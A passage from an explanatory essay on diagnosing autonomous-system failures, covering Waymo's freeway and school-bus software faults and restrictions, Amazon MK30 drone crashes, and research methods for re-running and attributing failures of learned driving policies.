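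Here too, the remedy for the early incidents did not address other causes. Better information about planned closures would help a car avoid a closed ramp in Phoenix, but it would help less when a car was already on the freeway and drove through a line of cones. Waymo attributed the Bay Area incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. NHTSA had already noted Waymo cars entering construction zones in an earlier investigation, which it closed in July 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

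When Waymo first filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covering 3,871 vehicles, it promised only unspecified software improvements and new operating procedures. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency recorded the restriction on freeway driving as the interim measure. Waymo's amended report of 2 July to NHTSA describes the final remedy in more detail:

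- The software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards.
- The car slows down when the software detects that it may be in a construction zone.
- The car responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo identifies planned construction zones more effectively and lets remote assistants do more for a car that has entered one.

The instruction to slow down is the most useful part if the diagnosis is wrong, because it makes a mistake less dangerous even when the software has failed to keep the car out of the zone. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction. All its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

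### When a restriction is the better inference

A restriction and a new capability can both pass the but-for test. The car in April would have stayed out of the water if it had been able to judge the flood, or if it had been kept off that road in heavy rain. But a restriction requires the investigator to know less about the cause. A new capability prevents recurrence only if it addresses the right cause, whereas a restriction works against every cause that operates under the excluded conditions, including causes nobody has found.

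A restriction is therefore the better inference while the diagnosis is doubtful, provided that the company can identify the dangerous conditions more reliably than the car can handle them. Freeways meet that test perfectly because a map shows where they are. Floods meet it fairly well because forecasts and local knowledge give some warning. School buses also meet it because they run on school days, at known hours and along planned routes.

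Waymo had a case for continuing to drive in Austin during those hours. It told NHTSA that the fault had caused no collisions and that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid people. The district's request covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Without robotaxis, passengers might have travelled in cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Waymo says its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do.

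The argument about detection is the weakest of these. States require traffic to stop because a child can step out from in front of a bus before an approaching driver has a clear view. The car in Santa Monica braked hard when a girl appeared, but still hit her. KSAT reported that, according to the Austin school district, one Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The overall crash record is also poor evidence of safety around stopped school buses, where the cars were known to be breaking the law.

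The argument about cost is stronger, but it supports a smaller restriction rather than no restriction. The district knows where and when its buses stop. With that timetable, Waymo could have kept its cars off those streets for the few minutes when buses were due, much as it later changed its maps to avoid flood-prone roads. Buses run late, so the exclusions would have needed some extra time, and cars would still have met a few buses elsewhere.

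On balance, Waymo should have restricted its service near bus stops in October, when it knew that its cars were passing buses and had not yet installed the fix. The last citation that Waymo linked to the fault came on 14 November. The company could defensibly have lifted the restriction once every car had the update, because it then had a plausible cause and a sensible remedy. The violations in December removed that justification, and the suspension the district requested would then have been a better response to the evidence than another software update.

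A restriction also needs a condition for lifting it, or a company may do so as soon as it has fixed the cause it knows about. Waymo could set one for school buses by putting a supervisor in some of its cars and counting how often the software would have passed a bus illegally. If the software makes no mistake in n encounters, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To show that the software illegally passes fewer than one bus in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten weeks, and any change to the relevant software would restart the count.

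## Amazon delivery drones that fell during tests, 2024

On the morning of 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones switched off their own motors more than 50 metres above the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon, and fell. The crashes injured nobody. Both drones were MK30s, six-propeller aircraft that weigh up to 82 pounds (37 kg) and fly themselves. A month earlier, Amazon had begun using the same model to deliver to customers in Arizona and Texas. As at Waymo, a software change seems to have exposed an existing design weakness.

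The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had switches underneath that closed when it touched the ground. Amazon left them off the MK30. Because the MK30 then crashed, it is easy to infer that it needs the capability those switches provided.

### Why the motors stopped

The fullest public account is a Bloomberg report, republished as Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). One drone had dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to an asphalt pad to land. It cut power to its propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, the other did the same at 183 feet (56 metres) above a taxiway. Citing NTSB documents, the report describes this sequence:

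1. A software update made the lidar that measures the drones' height easier for rain to confuse.
2. In light rain, the lidar gave false readings.
3. From those readings, the software determined that the drone had landed.
4. The software shut down the motors, as it would after a real landing.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of the drones, gives the formal probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of power. It doesn't mention lidar or rain. According to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025), the NTSB also told the New York Post that the drones had wrongly determined they had touched down.

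Sources disagree about the role of rain. Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents* cites a report that Amazon linked the crashes to a software problem and light rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day.

Both accounts could be true if the NTSB took its weather data from a nearby station. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on another test accident at Pendleton used an observation from a station a nautical mile away, made 20 minutes after the crash. Such an observation could easily miss a brief drizzle. Rain probably contributed, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the false altitude and the software update.

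### What the switches would have changed

The MK27 also had a lidar and two metal prongs called squat switches, which the drone's weight pushed in when it landed. According to one unnamed person quoted by Claims Journal, the navigation system confirmed a landing if two of these three sensors agreed. At 217 feet, neither switch would have been pressed, so a false lidar reading alone would not have confirmed a landing, and the motors would have kept running.

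This could have saved the MK30s only if Amazon had kept the two-out-of-three vote in the new design, the motor shutdown had depended on it, and the software update had left it intact. These assumptions are plausible, but the public description of the vote comes from a single source.

Both switches would also have had to work. Once the lidar wrongly indicates a landing, one switch stuck in the pressed position is enough to complete a false majority. If the lidar fails this way with probability p on a given flight, and each switch independently sticks with probability q, the probability of a false landing is:

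P = 2pq + q² − 2pq²

Suppose the lidar fails on one flight in 1,000 and each switch on one in 10,000. The vote then gives a false landing about once in 4.8 million flights, compared with once in 1,000 for the lidar alone. But if rain makes the lidar fail on every flight, the rate rises to about one flight in 5,000. These failure rates are invented, and the results hold only if the sensors fail independently. If water could also short-circuit a switch, the vote would help less in rain, when it is needed.

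The vote would have kept the motors running, but the drones would still have had to land while the lidar gave a false height. Software that relied on that height might have crashed a drone by descending too fast or by hovering until the battery ran down. One crude solution is to descend slowly until the switches close, which takes about a minute from 66 metres at one metre per second.

The MK27 is a useful comparison because it had a mechanism that would have interrupted the sequence. A better safety record for the MK27 would be much weaker evidence, since the two models differ in many other ways. The MK30 before the update is a closer comparison. That version also lacked the switches but has no publicly reported crash of this kind, so the update and the lack of a second check were probably joint causes. Reversing the update would remove one source of false readings, while a second check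 would also protect the drone from others.

### Amazon's objection

Three people familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that the missing switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting misleading and said it was "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors.

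Taken literally, her objection would rule out almost any lesson from an accident, including the one Amazon drew. She also said that the company now used multiple sensor inputs so that an errant lidar reading could not cause an accident, which is a claim that replacing one system with another prevents crashes.

A narrower version of the objection is much stronger. Even if squat switches would have been enough, they may not be the only way to confirm a landing. For example, the software could reduce power slightly before cutting it and use an accelerometer to check whether the drone starts to fall. It could also compare the drone's altitude from satellite positioning with the known elevation of the landing pad. The heights of 217 and 183 feet in the accident account must have been measured somehow, and if the drones measured them, they had data that contradicted the lidar.

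Amazon may also have had good reasons to drop the switches. It designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' yards, while the MK30 releases packages from about 13 feet up. Removing parts saves weight and money. But the MK30 still lands at the end of every flight, so it needs to detect touchdown reliably.

It is unclear when Amazon replicated the switches. If it did so before the December crashes, the replacement failed to prevent them. If it did so afterwards, the replacement is part of the remedy, and Amazon in effect agreed that the drone needed another check.

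### Which requirement the remedy met

The crashes support two requirements. The drone must not stop its motors until a second, independent source confirms that it has landed, and it must measure its height correctly in rain.

Amazon's use of multiple sensor inputs addresses the need for confirmation if the inputs are independent. Two lidars in the same rain would not be independent, nor would two different sensors whose readings pass through the same faulty software. Kudrna declined to describe how the new system works, so outsiders can't check whether its inputs are independent. In a post about its testing, Amazon shows that it understands the principle by giving the example of a component and its backup sharing a power source as a weakness to design out.

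There is no comparable public evidence that the lidar now works in rain. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that on 12 March 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a test plan covering updates to the altitude-sensing systems. The FAA's statement does not mention rain.

Independent confirmation is the more important requirement because it prevents a mid-air shutdown whatever caused the false reading. It would work even if there was no rain on 16 December. It also covers a problem that Amazon found in Arizona, where dust could interfere with an altitude sensor. A lidar that worked in rain might still have failed in dust. Amazon said dust had never caused a safety problem in flight, but it paused deliveries from January to the end of March 2025 while it made improvements.

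A drone that avoids shutting down still can't deliver in the rain if it can't measure its height. Amazon could fix the lidar, use another sensor, or keep the drones on the ground in wet weather.

Requiring more evidence of a landing also creates a risk that a drone will land without registering it and keep its motors running. A test on 21 February 2025 shows how dangerous that could be. As an MK30 hovered over a delivery site, another drone flew above it to make it descend. The MK30 hit a cart that testers had placed there and came to rest on the ground, then unexpectedly climbed, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB blamed the MK30's failure to keep clear of the cart and did not say that the drone had failed to detect the landing. Amazon still needs to test for both false and missed landing detections, because someone may walk up to a drone that appears to have landed.

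### Whether these requirements anticipated later crashes

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The weather was clear and calm, and neither drone was landing, so a lidar that worked in rain would not have helped, nor would independent confirmation of landing.

The times below come from NTSB Reports' copies of two NTSB records, *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

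| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstructions |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 9:49 | A drone flying at about 200 feet hits the crane |
| 9:56 | Another drone leaves the delivery center |
| 9:58 | It hits the crane too |

The crews normally scanned only twice a day, in the morning and around midday. An extra scan at 8:30 would probably have prevented both collisions, but even hourly scans could leave a new crane undetected for up to an hour. A drone that detected cranes itself would avoid that delay. At the MK30's reported speed of 67 mph, it would need to recognise the boom from about 150 metres away to have five seconds to avoid it.

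Amazon resumed deliveries in Tolleson two days later. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Amazon drone deliveries to resume in Tolleson following crash*, the company said it was confident there was no problem with the drones or their technology, but added visual inspections to look for cranes. Amazon had anticipated this hazard, since it had put a crane in the drones' path during earlier tests. Its statement makes sense only if it relied on maps and ground crews, rather than the drone's sensors, to keep a cruising drone away from cranes. The NTSB records give no probable cause.

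The December requirement seems to cover the crane too if it is broadened to say that no single source of information should be enough to put the drone in danger. That source was the lidar in December and the morning scan in Tolleson. But a principle this broad fits many accidents once they have happened. To apply it before an accident, engineers would have to list every decision that could bring down a drone, the information behind it, and what would happen if that information were wrong. Such a list might well have included the morning scan.

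In December, two drones of the same model fell within four minutes of each other at Pendleton. This gave Amazon reason to suspect that after one unexplained loss, the next drone was in danger too. In Tolleson, the second drone took off seven minutes after the first one's data stopped, so a rule to stop launches as soon as a drone unexpectedly lost contact would have prevented the second collision, even if nobody knew about the crane. The second drone at Pendleton may already have been in the air when the first fell, so it might have needed an instruction to delay its landing instead.

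Later accidents are a clearer example of one failure foreshadowing another. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an overhead internet cable as it climbed from a customer's yard in Waco, Texas. The drone damaged its propellers but made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", an automatic landing in a clear spot. Amazon paid to repair the cable and apologized to the customer, FLYING reported.

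A year later, on 20 November 2026, another Amazon drone hit a fiber-optic cable while climbing away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. It lost a propeller and came down on a neighbor's garage or shed, tangled in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. Jackson and Cooper (2026) reported in *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo* that the FAA is investigating.

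The requirements from December 2024 don't address either cable. Waco implies that the drone must detect thin cables above a yard or climb out along the path it safely descended, and this requirement would have applied directly in Michigan. Amazon has not publicly explained what it changed after Waco, so it may have missed this requirement or tried to meet it and failed. An MK30 also hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026, but SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* (2026) gives no cause, so that crash can't be used to test any of these requirements.

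The Michigan crash also suggests a possible gap in Amazon's tests of the MK30. Amazon uses software to stop one motor in flight and checks that the drone can still return to its launch site. Stopping a motor this way leaves the propeller attached and the rest of the aircraft undamaged, whereas a cable can tear off a propeller and pull the drone off course. A requirement to survive the loss of one motor therefore needs to specify how the motor is lost, and the tests should include a collision with a cable.

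## Re-running the failures of a learned driving policy

Developers of a learned driving policy can re-run a failure in simulation with a different planner, a different scene or a retrained policy, and compare the results. They cannot switch off one of the policy's abilities for a test, as Amazon's engineers can switch off one of a drone's motors. Researchers have tried several ways of re-running failures, though in some of their experiments the car under test follows written rules and only the surrounding traffic's behavior is learned.

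### Restarting just before the collision

Large-scale simulation produces many collisions, including some that no planner could have avoided. (The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed.) To set those aside, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, restart each failed run shortly before the collision with a modified planner in control. If the collision happens at step n, each step lasts Δt seconds and the car's minimum reaction time is ρ seconds, the new run begins at:

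restart step = n − ⌈ρ / Δt⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole step. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the reaction time is 1.5 seconds and the collision happens at step 80, the simulation restarts at step 80 − 15 = 65. The modified planner drives from there, and the other cars choose their actions again. In Waymo's Chandler reconstructions, by contrast, the other vehicle followed a fixed path.

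The restart is deliberately late, because a planner that took over at the beginning and drove slightly slower might miss the other car purely through timing. But which collisions count as avoidable depends partly on the length of the window. The modified planner can act as soon as the run restarts, so ρ is in effect its warning time. Nishiyama and colleagues used two seconds. Their simulated car had a top speed of 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so by the formula v/2a from the Tempe calculations, it needed one second's warning to stop for something stationary. A car on a highway at 30 m/s (67 mph) that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 2.1 seconds. With a two-second restart, its collisions with stopped vehicles could count as unavoidable even though slightly earlier braking would have prevented them.

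The researchers first kept the planner's design and tried up to 100 combinations of three settings, one for how hard it brakes and two for the angle ahead within which it considers other vehicles. If no combination avoided the collision, they switched to a different driving policy. At each step, this policy sampled 30 possible actions and took the one that a neural network rated least likely to end in a collision.

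The planner under test was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of written formulas for following other vehicles. Learned policies drove the two other cars at a junction without traffic lights. The researchers used one set of 50 policies that behaved much alike and another set of 50 chosen to be as varied as possible. They did 15,000 runs with each set in each of two scenes.

| Scene and traffic | Collisions | Other settings avoid it | Only the other driver avoids it | Neither avoids it |
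|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across, similar policies | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across, varied policies | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side, similar policies | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side, varied policies | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Varied traffic exposed far more failures, about ten times as many in the crossing scene. Altogether, 377 of the 511 collisions were avoidable with at least one modification. If other settings were enough to avoid a collision, the planner already had the necessary ability and needed tuning. If only the other driver avoided it, the planner may have lacked an ability. For example, the planner could not steer around anything because it controlled only speed.

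"Avoidable" is a weaker finding than it sounds, because the search could pick new settings for each collision, knowing how that run had ended. No single combination of settings had to prevent all 241 collisions in the "other settings" column, or to keep the more than 59,000 collision-free runs free of collisions. In one case, the car ahead stopped suddenly at a corner. The planner braked, then accelerated into it, because the car had left the narrow angle that the planner considered. A wider angle should have prevented the collision, but Nishiyama and colleagues acknowledge that it could also affect driving elsewhere. An engineer would have to test the wider angle in all the other scenes before making it a requirement.

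"Unavoidable" means only that 100 combinations and one alternative driver failed to avoid the collision. Some of these collisions were clearly useless as tests, such as those in which another car left its course and drove aggressively at the car under test. A better driver might have avoided others.

### Finding the faulty decision in a recording

A restart can establish that a collision was avoidable without revealing which part of the software went wrong. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, look for the faulty part in the recording itself, without re-running anything. They worked mainly with Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Its modules for perception, prediction, planning and control pass messages to one another, and the recording preserves those messages. The analysis has four steps:

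1. Cut the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and describe each by the road layout, the nearby road users and the car's plans.
2. Discard stretches in which the car is away from junctions, crosswalks and stop signs and has nobody near it.
3. Mark the frames with risky predictions or decisions, such as overtaking at a junction, using rules drawn from California's traffic law and driver's handbook.
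4. In each marked frame, compare what the software predicted and planned with what happened later in the recording.

The last step is to check whether the software dismissed the other vehicle as unimportant or predicted the wrong path for it. If it did neither, the next check is whether it made a bad decision, such as overtaking, or planned an unsafe speed. If the plan was sound, the final check is whether the car failed to follow it, for example because it skidded.

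In one example, the first two steps cut 17 seconds of recording to four. The car overtook another vehicle at a junction because it had failed to predict the path of a third. By the time it predicted that path correctly, it was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres away. Sun and colleagues also list skidding among the causes. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 39 km/h on a dry road stops in a little over 8 metres, so the late prediction and the slippery road may well have been joint causes.

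The method found at least one causal event in 103 of the 110 simulated accidents. It found a loss of control in all 103, unsafe speed planning 67 times, a wrong predicted path 51 times, a wrongly dismissed vehicle 26 times and a bad driving decision 17 times. Those 103 accidents averaged more than two and a half events each.

The loss of control was so common because all the accidents happened in simulated rain or snow. This loss of control resembles the oxygen in Pearl's example of the fire. To find out how much it mattered, engineers would need to know how often the car also skidded in the 1,129 test runs without an accident.

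Sun and colleagues then planted eight faults in Apollo, one at a time, and recorded 1,206 more accidents. The method identified the right kind of event in 96 percent of the accidents caused by prediction faults and 86 percent of those caused by planning faults. When it failed, two or three related events had often occurred together. The researchers chose as the main cause an event that had lasted much longer than the others. This rule is doubtful because Uber's suppression of braking in Tempe lasted only a second.

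A planted fault also does not necessarily cause every crash that follows it. Because the accidents were simulated, the researchers could have removed the fault and run the same scene again. It would make sense to combine the two approaches, using the recording to draw up a short list of possible causes and re-runs to test each one.

Analysing messages works only if the driving system produces messages that contain the necessary information. When Sun and colleagues tried Autoware, another driving system, its messages lacked two of the fields they needed, so the method could no longer identify wrongly dismissed vehicles or bad driving decisions. An end-to-end policy, which turns camera images directly into a driving plan or commands, may have no such messages.

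### What the policy observes, does and learns from

With a policy like that, an engineer can still intervene in three places:

- what the policy observes, for example by hiding a pedestrian or delaying the images;
- what it does, for example by replacing its command with braking half a second earlier;
- the data it learns from, by adding or removing examples, retraining it and running the result.

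Changing the observations can reveal which information the policy relies on. Replacing its commands, which is roughly what the restarts do, can establish that a different action would have been enough to prevent the failure. But making a simulated car brake by overriding the policy does not teach the policy to brake, and only retraining can show that it is able to acquire that capability.

Hiding parts of a policy's input is useful because learned policies can be right for the wrong reasons. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called one form of this causal confusion. It arises in imitation learning, where developers train a policy to copy an expert's actions. Suppose the training images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is almost always on during braking, so the policy can learn to brake when it sees the light. It then copies the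 recordings well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the car brakes. Covering the light in the images would expose the mistake because the policy would stop braking, whereas it would still brake if a pedestrian were covered.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, ran a similar test on vision-language models, networks that take images and text as input and produce text. They trained five such models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. They then took frames from before the collision and masked the object that would cause the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background.

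Human participants changed their decisions most often when the cause of the accident was masked. The models mostly did not show this pattern. Depending on the model and its training, they changed their decisions in 31 to 52 percent of cases when the cause was masked, and in 31 to 55 percent when an irrelevant object was. For one model, the rates for all three kinds of masking were within 0.1 percentage points of one another.

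This is good evidence that the models were not basing their actions on the object that mattered. It would be even more informative to know how often each model changes its decision when it is rerun on the same unmasked input. If that rate is also around 45 percent, the main problem is unstable decisions. Masking can also mislead because a blank patch is unfamiliar, and the policy may be responding to the patch.

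The solver-based questioning of Judson and colleagues avoids both problems because it changes named quantities, such as another car's position, and covers every value in a range. The solver took about eight seconds to establish how their simulated cars would respond to different turn signals, and two to five minutes when the other car could be anywhere within a range of positions. A question about position alone still could not distinguish the careful car from the crash-seeking one, because each would have stayed put for some positions of the other car and moved for others.

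These were small learned policies with a handful of inputs, inside deterministic programs. Judson and colleagues left deep neural networks to future work. Their policies took in a position and a signal, but a policy that works from camera images takes in a huge number of pixel values, so for now engineers mostly have to rely on masks and repeated runs.

### Retraining, and what else it changes

Oh and Lee also trained each model twice to produce the same kind of answer about the same accident videos. In one version, the answer included a passage of counterfactual reasoning before the decision, explaining what would have prevented the accident, much as an investigator would. Developers have hoped that such reasoning would teach driving models about causes.

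With the extra reasoning, one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correctly chose to stop in 46 percent of the videos that called for stopping, up from 22 percent. A developer who re-tested the model only on these videos might conclude that it had acquired the missing capability.

The other results point to a simpler explanation, that the model had become more likely to brake whatever was in front of it. Where the right choice was to keep going, its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 percent. On ordinary videos with no accident, it chose to stop or slow in 69 percent of cases with the reasoning and 25 percent without it. After further training with rewards, the rates were still 61 to 67 percent with the reasoning and 12 to 22 percent without it. Developers want a model that brakes when necessary and not otherwise, so every re-run of a failure needs a matching run in which braking would be wrong.

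Retraining can also disturb manoeuvres unrelated to the failure. In a separate comparison on ordinary driving, Oh and Lee counted how often a model planned to move at least 30 centimetres sideways. Training with counterfactual reasoning cut the rate from 8.9 to 3.1 percent overall, and from 29.5 to 11.2 percent in cases where the recorded driver had moved left. Much recorded driving is straight ahead, so a model's average error can fall even as the model gets worse at turning.

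Developers can use the same approach to trace a failure back to the policy's training data. Suppose a policy drives past a road worker's hand-held stop sign, and the developers suspect that its training data included too few of these signs. They could add 5,000 clips that show them, retrain the policy and re-run the failure. If the policy now stops, the added signs may be the reason, but 5,000 clips of any roadworks might have had the same effect. Retraining another copy on 5,000 roadworks clips without hand-held stop signs would help to distinguish the two explanations. Developers should also train several copies of each version, because policies trained on identical data can behave differently if training starts from different random values.

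Testing many suspected groups of clips this way takes a lot of computation, since each group requires new training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how removing a training example would change the policy, without retraining the policy. The estimates can be poor for large neural networks, so they are a reasonable way to choose which clips to test, but developers still need to retrain the policy to confirm the result.

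### When no single change explains the failure

Masks, overrides and retraining usually change one thing at a time, so they inherit the weaknesses of the but-for test. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that deals with several of them. In a simplified version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of conditions caused an outcome if:

- the conditions and the outcome both occurred;
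- the outcome would not have occurred if those conditions had been different, possibly with some other facts held as they actually were;
- no smaller part of the set passes the same test.

Holding other facts fixed deals with pre-emption. In the example of Suzy and Billy, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone never reaches the window. Without Suzy's throw, the window then survives, so her throw was the cause.

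The definition also indicates how many repairs a failure needs. If an unrecognised sign and faulty braking software were each enough to cause a crash, the pair counts as the cause, and both need repair. If the crash required both faults, each counts as a cause by itself, and repairing either would prevent the crash.

However, to use the definition, an engineer needs a model with a separate variable for each condition, and a learned policy has no variable for "recognised the sign". The definition also gives a yes or no for one event, but developers with a limited budget want to know how much each repair would achieve across many runs.

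Shapley values can divide the improvement among the repairs. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share a group's gains among its members. Here, the method averages what each repair adds across every order in which engineers could make the repairs. The failure rates in this example are invented.

| Version of the software | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| As built | 0.40 |
| Perception fixed | 0.30 |
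| Prediction fixed | 0.25 |
| Both fixed | 0.02 |

Fixing perception lowers the rate by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.23 if prediction is already fixed. Fixing prediction lowers it by 0.15 if it comes first and by 0.28 if it comes second. The shares are:

perception: (0.10 + 0.23) / 2 = 0.165

prediction: (0.15 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.215

The two shares add up to the whole improvement of 0.38. But a company that fixed only perception would gain 0.10, not perception's share of 0.165. Making both repairs gains 0.13 more than the sum of their separate gains, and the method splits this extra gain equally between them. The equal split is a fairness convention that no experiment could confirm. If the acceptable failure rate is 0.05, both repairs are necessary regardless of their shares.

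If neither repair ever causes a new failure, the extra gain means that in at least 13 of every 100 runs, each fault was enough to cause the failure without the other. Up to 10 more runs in every 100 could be of this kind, depending on how many failures either repair alone would have prevented. Engineers can't work out the exact number from the four rates. They would have to re-run the same scenes with each version, keep the traffic and random events the same, and compare the results run by run.

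They would also need to define "perception fixed". In simulation, the easiest way to fix perception is to give the planner the true position of everything around it. A re-run done this way measures what perfect perception would achieve, and a real improvement would probably achieve less.

When a system has many components, engineers can't test every version, but they can sample some of the possible orders or fit a simpler model to the results. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method for dividing a safety requirement among components. (SOTIF, or safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards from the limits of a system working as designed.) The method is to disturb the components at random, record how the system responds, fit a model to the responses and calculate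 Shapley values from that model.

Yu and colleagues start from an acceptable level of risk instead of an incident. One figure they cite, based on US accident data, is about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in 1.5 million hours. They then work backwards to how often perception may fail, using a sum over all the system's limitations:

risk = Σ P(limitation) × P(dangerous scene | limitation) × P(no control | dangerous scene) × P(harm | no control)

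The sum treats the limitations as mutually exclusive, and Yu and colleagues argue that any overlap would only lower the true risk. That is right if two limitations together do no more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but wrong if they cause harm only in combination, as an old feature and a new prediction method did in Waymo's school bus failure. If engineers test each of these limitations in an otherwise faultless car, every term in the sum is zero, so the calculated risk is also zero even though the limitations can cause a crash together.

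Yu and colleagues also assume that planning adds almost nothing to the risk, because developers can verify it thoroughly in simulation. Sun and colleagues found 67 cases of unsafe speed planning in 110 accidents with Apollo, which suggests that this assumption needs checking for each system.

### From "would have prevented" to a failure rate

In the Tempe calculations, a change either prevented the crash or did not. With a learned policy, a failure may not recur even when nothing is changed, because the policy may choose its actions partly at random, and simulated traffic and sensor noise usually vary too. If the original policy fails in 40 percent of re-runs, a single pass by a repaired version is very little evidence that the repair worked, because the original would have passed 60 percent of the time.

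The claim that a repair "would have prevented" the failure therefore becomes a difference between two rates:

effect of the repair = failure rate as built − failure rate with the repair

Both rates need enough runs for a precise comparison. If 300 runs of each version gave rates of 0.40 and 0.30, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.02 to 0.18. The repair probably helps, but its effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the observed difference. Using the same random events for both versions usually narrows this interval.

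The runs should keep whatever the incident's record establishes, as in Pearl's procedure, and vary only the rest, so that the difference applies to the actual incident.

By the 3/n rule from the school bus calculation, 300 independent runs without a failure show only that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The rule works because a policy that fails 1 percent of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, chance of passing all 300. At that failure rate, a fleet that met the situation 1,000 times a week would fail about ten times a week.

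The runs also have to be independent. Running a deterministic simulation 300 times gives no more information than running it once. If 300 runs consist of 30 scenes repeated ten times each, and the repeats nearly always agree, the 300 runs give little more information than 30 would, and the limit rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent.

Trying many settings in search of a remedy can also turn up one that passes a re-run by luck. If each of 100 settings has a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. A setting found this way needs testing on runs that were not used in the search.

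### Measuring the distance to a failure

Estimating a very low failure rate takes many runs, most of them uneventful. In *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness*, Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023) instead start with ordinary drives and make other drivers more aggressive, more distracted, slower to react, more likely to ignore signs and lights, or unable to see the autonomous car until it is close. The counterfactual safety margin is the smallest degree of misbehavior at which the probability of a collision exceeds a chosen threshold.

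Suppose the driver behind looks away from the road, and the probability of a collision is 2 percent if they look away for one second, 4 percent for two and 20 percent for three. With a threshold of 5 percent, the margin lies between two and three seconds. A developer could then require the car to drive so that someone behind it can look away for two seconds with no more than a 5 percent chance of a collision.

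To check the measure, Zanardi and colleagues made two worse versions of a simulated driver, one with observations delayed by 0.2 seconds and one that could see only 10 metres. Both had fairly consistently smaller margins than the original, as expected. All three drivers were rule-based, so the result still needs repeating with learned policies. That should be practical, because the method can simulate distraction and slow reactions by changing only what a driver observes, without access to the policy itself.

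Collisions became more likely on average as other drivers behaved worse, but not in every scene. Sometimes very bad driving prevented a collision that milder misbehavior would have caused, presumably because the cars no longer reached the same place at the same time. A margin from a single scene can therefore be the result of chance timing.

Zanardi and colleagues also show how an insurer or regulator could estimate the margin without knowing the car's policy. For the lower bound, the simulated car repeats its recorded path whatever the others do. For the upper bound, it makes the best response anyone could calculate. The true margin should lie between the two if the car's reactions are never worse than no reaction. That is usually a fair assumption, but a car that brakes sharply for something harmless can cause a rear-end collision.

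### Errors in the simulator

More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct errors that the simulator repeats in every run. If the simulated road has too much grip, every version of the software will stop too easily. Some of this error cancels when engineers compare two versions, but not if the repair depends on the part of the simulation that is wrong. For example, a policy retrained to recognise hand-held signs might pass because simulated signs are cleaner and easier to see than real ones.

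Suppose the simulated failure rate for each version could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction. If the measured improvement is 0.10, the true improvement could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.20, even after a million runs.

Before testing a remedy, engineers should therefore run the original policy in the reconstructed scene and check that it fails in roughly the same way and at the same moment as it did on the road. If it does not, the reconstruction has left out something that mattered, and a repaired policy's success there is not evidence that the repair would have prevented the incident. Engineers should also reconstruct drives that went well and check that the original policy succeeds in them, because a simulator in which everything fails would pass the first check.

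Staging a few of the scenes on a closed course, as Thatcham did with the Volvo, would test the simulator more directly. Thirty staged runs are far too few to establish a failure rate of 1 percent, but they would probably be enough to show whether a failure rate that is 2 percent in simulation is closer to 20 percent on a real road.

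## Finding the decisive error when language-model agents fail

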